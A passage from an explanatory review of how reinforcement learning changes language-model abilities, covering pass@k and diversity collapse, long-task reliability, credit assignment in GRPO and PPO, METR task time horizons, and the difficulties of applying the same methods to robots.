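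Tracking individual problems provides the most useful evidence for reconciling the two sides. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that after RL, the model could solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. In the example with 100 problems, gaining five and losing ten would lower pass@100 from 80 to 75 per cent, hiding the five gains. Restricting the updates to the hardest group of training problems raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

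A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. A better comparison would start from one model, track gains and losses separately, and keep increasing the original model's attempts until the share of problems it solved levelled off.

### How better steps make longer tasks possible

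The distinction between sharpening old abilities and adding new ones also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but now it can complete the whole task in a practical number of attempts.

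This would help with a weakness that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR found that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. But reliable execution helps little if the model chooses the wrong plan. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qin and colleagues found that RL mainly made models more reliable on mathematics they already knew how to do, while weak planning left a "coverage wall" on more novel problems.

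RL can also teach a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers removed all puzzles with solutions of the form A/B + C, or longer forms built on it, from the training data. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still learned to use the form, first with three numbers and then with four. Before RL, it could write such expressions but very rarely used them for the puzzles that needed them. So RL added a skill only if knowing when to use a form counts as part of the skill.

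A model needs to learn the separate skills before RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways to prepare a model for RL on questions that require a chain of facts. One model first learned to recall single facts and to use facts from a supplied text, and the other learned to imitate complete chains. After RL, the first model scored 30 per cent on unfamiliar questions with the longest chains, and the second scored 15 per cent. Imitating complete chains helped more on questions like those in training.

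### Finding paths on a graph

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares RL with imitation more exactly by reducing planning to finding a path on a graph. The main graph has 100 points, and any two have a 15 per cent chance of being connected. A very small transformer receives a start and a target and outputs the points of a path one by one. It trains on about a fifth of the possible pairs, with ten randomly generated paths for each, and is tested on the rest.

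Wang and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate these paths learns how often each next point occurred, given the current point and the target. If training paths to T passed through B ten times and continued to C on eight of those occasions, the model at B chooses C 80 per cent of the time. If no path to T ever passed through B, the training data do not constrain its choice. The model does not combine a known route from B to C with a known route from C to T to get a route from B to T.

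With a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, the policy gradient loss is the same as the loss for imitating the correct paths the model has just produced. RL does better than imitating the original data because these paths can include ones that the data lacked. The result supports part of each side's case, since the model must first produce a new path by chance but does not need to have been shown it.

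However, the policy gradient reduces the variety of the model's answers, even after every training answer is correct. If two routes are equally good but a batch happens to contain seven examples of one and three of the other, the update makes the first more probable, so it is likely to be more common in the next batch. Nothing corrects the imbalance, so one route can eventually disappear. This could explain why pass@k falls at large k. Penalising departures from the original model preserves more variety but can reduce accuracy.

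Q-learning can keep several good routes and learn from paths that another version of the model produced, but researchers rarely use it for language models. Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in Blocksworld, a planning test in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks. Their proofs assume that the next choice depends only on the current point and the target, which is too simple for an agent that has to remember what it has tried.

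### Which action earned the reward

A language agent may edit files and run commands hundreds of times before a test shows whether its program works. Reinforcement learning then requires determining which of these actions helped, a problem called credit assignment.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which trained most of the models in Yue and colleagues' study, compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Before any rescaling, each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes a pointless search more likely if the attempt succeeded and a good first step less likely if it failed. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a long task has more actions to evaluate, and each attempt takes more computation.

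PPO instead trains a network to estimate values throughout the task, so each action can have its own advantage. These estimates must be accurate far from the end of the task, where errors were largest in the offline RL experiments.

Another solution is to reward individual steps. In Wang and colleagues' graph, the model gets 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each move along a connection that does not exist. Without these penalties, Q-learning's values became biased. This can happen when an illegal jump to a point near the target inherits that point's high value. The penalty corrects the value of the jump. A program can easily check whether a connection exists, but checking whether an agent was right to open a particular file is much harder.

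### How long the tasks have become

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a human expert. It fits a curve to an agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this 50 per cent time horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

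In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The warning about 16 hours applied to the older tasks, which could not have supported such a figure.

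The same proportional increase in time horizon can be a larger or smaller improvement depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The time horizon also does not isolate the effect of RL. It measures a whole system, including the model and the software that gives it tools, and newer models differ from older ones in size and original training data. It does not count planning steps either. METR notes that agents often write in one pass what a person would write in several rounds. A 5 km walk takes a person about 80 minutes, but the robot in the earlier example made 25,000 decisions over that distance.

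METR's results also show that length alone does not determine failure. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have six identical results. Many failures must therefore come from something specific to the task, such as a missing skill or a bad plan, rather than from small risks that add up over time.

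Agents do worse on ordinary work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

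Such work is often harder to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the new tests, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It adds that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm. The result fits what one would expect from RL, but the test does not separate the effect of RL from other causes.

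### What carries over to robots

A robot can also start RL with a policy trained on recordings, as Kobayashi and colleagues' simulated agents did. Its first attempts would then contain more successes to learn from. A language model could add subgoals in words, such as "look for a bridge", even if no recorded robot had ever looked for one. The robot would still have to find the bridge and drive there.

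The large number of attempts is harder to reproduce with a robot. A computer can restore the same files and start 64 coding attempts at once. A robot moving at 1 m per second would need almost 90 hours to attempt a 5 km route 64 times, without counting the trips back to the start. A simulator can reset the robot immediately, but a policy trained there must also work on real streets.

Checking success is easier for navigation than for many other robot tasks. If a tracking system measures the robot's position, a program can check whether it has reached the goal. There is no such test for tidying a kitchen, so a person may have to judge the result. Mistakes are also harder to recover from for a robot than for a language model. A language model can discard a bad line of algebra and start again, while a robot that falls down the stairs may need repairs before its next attempt.
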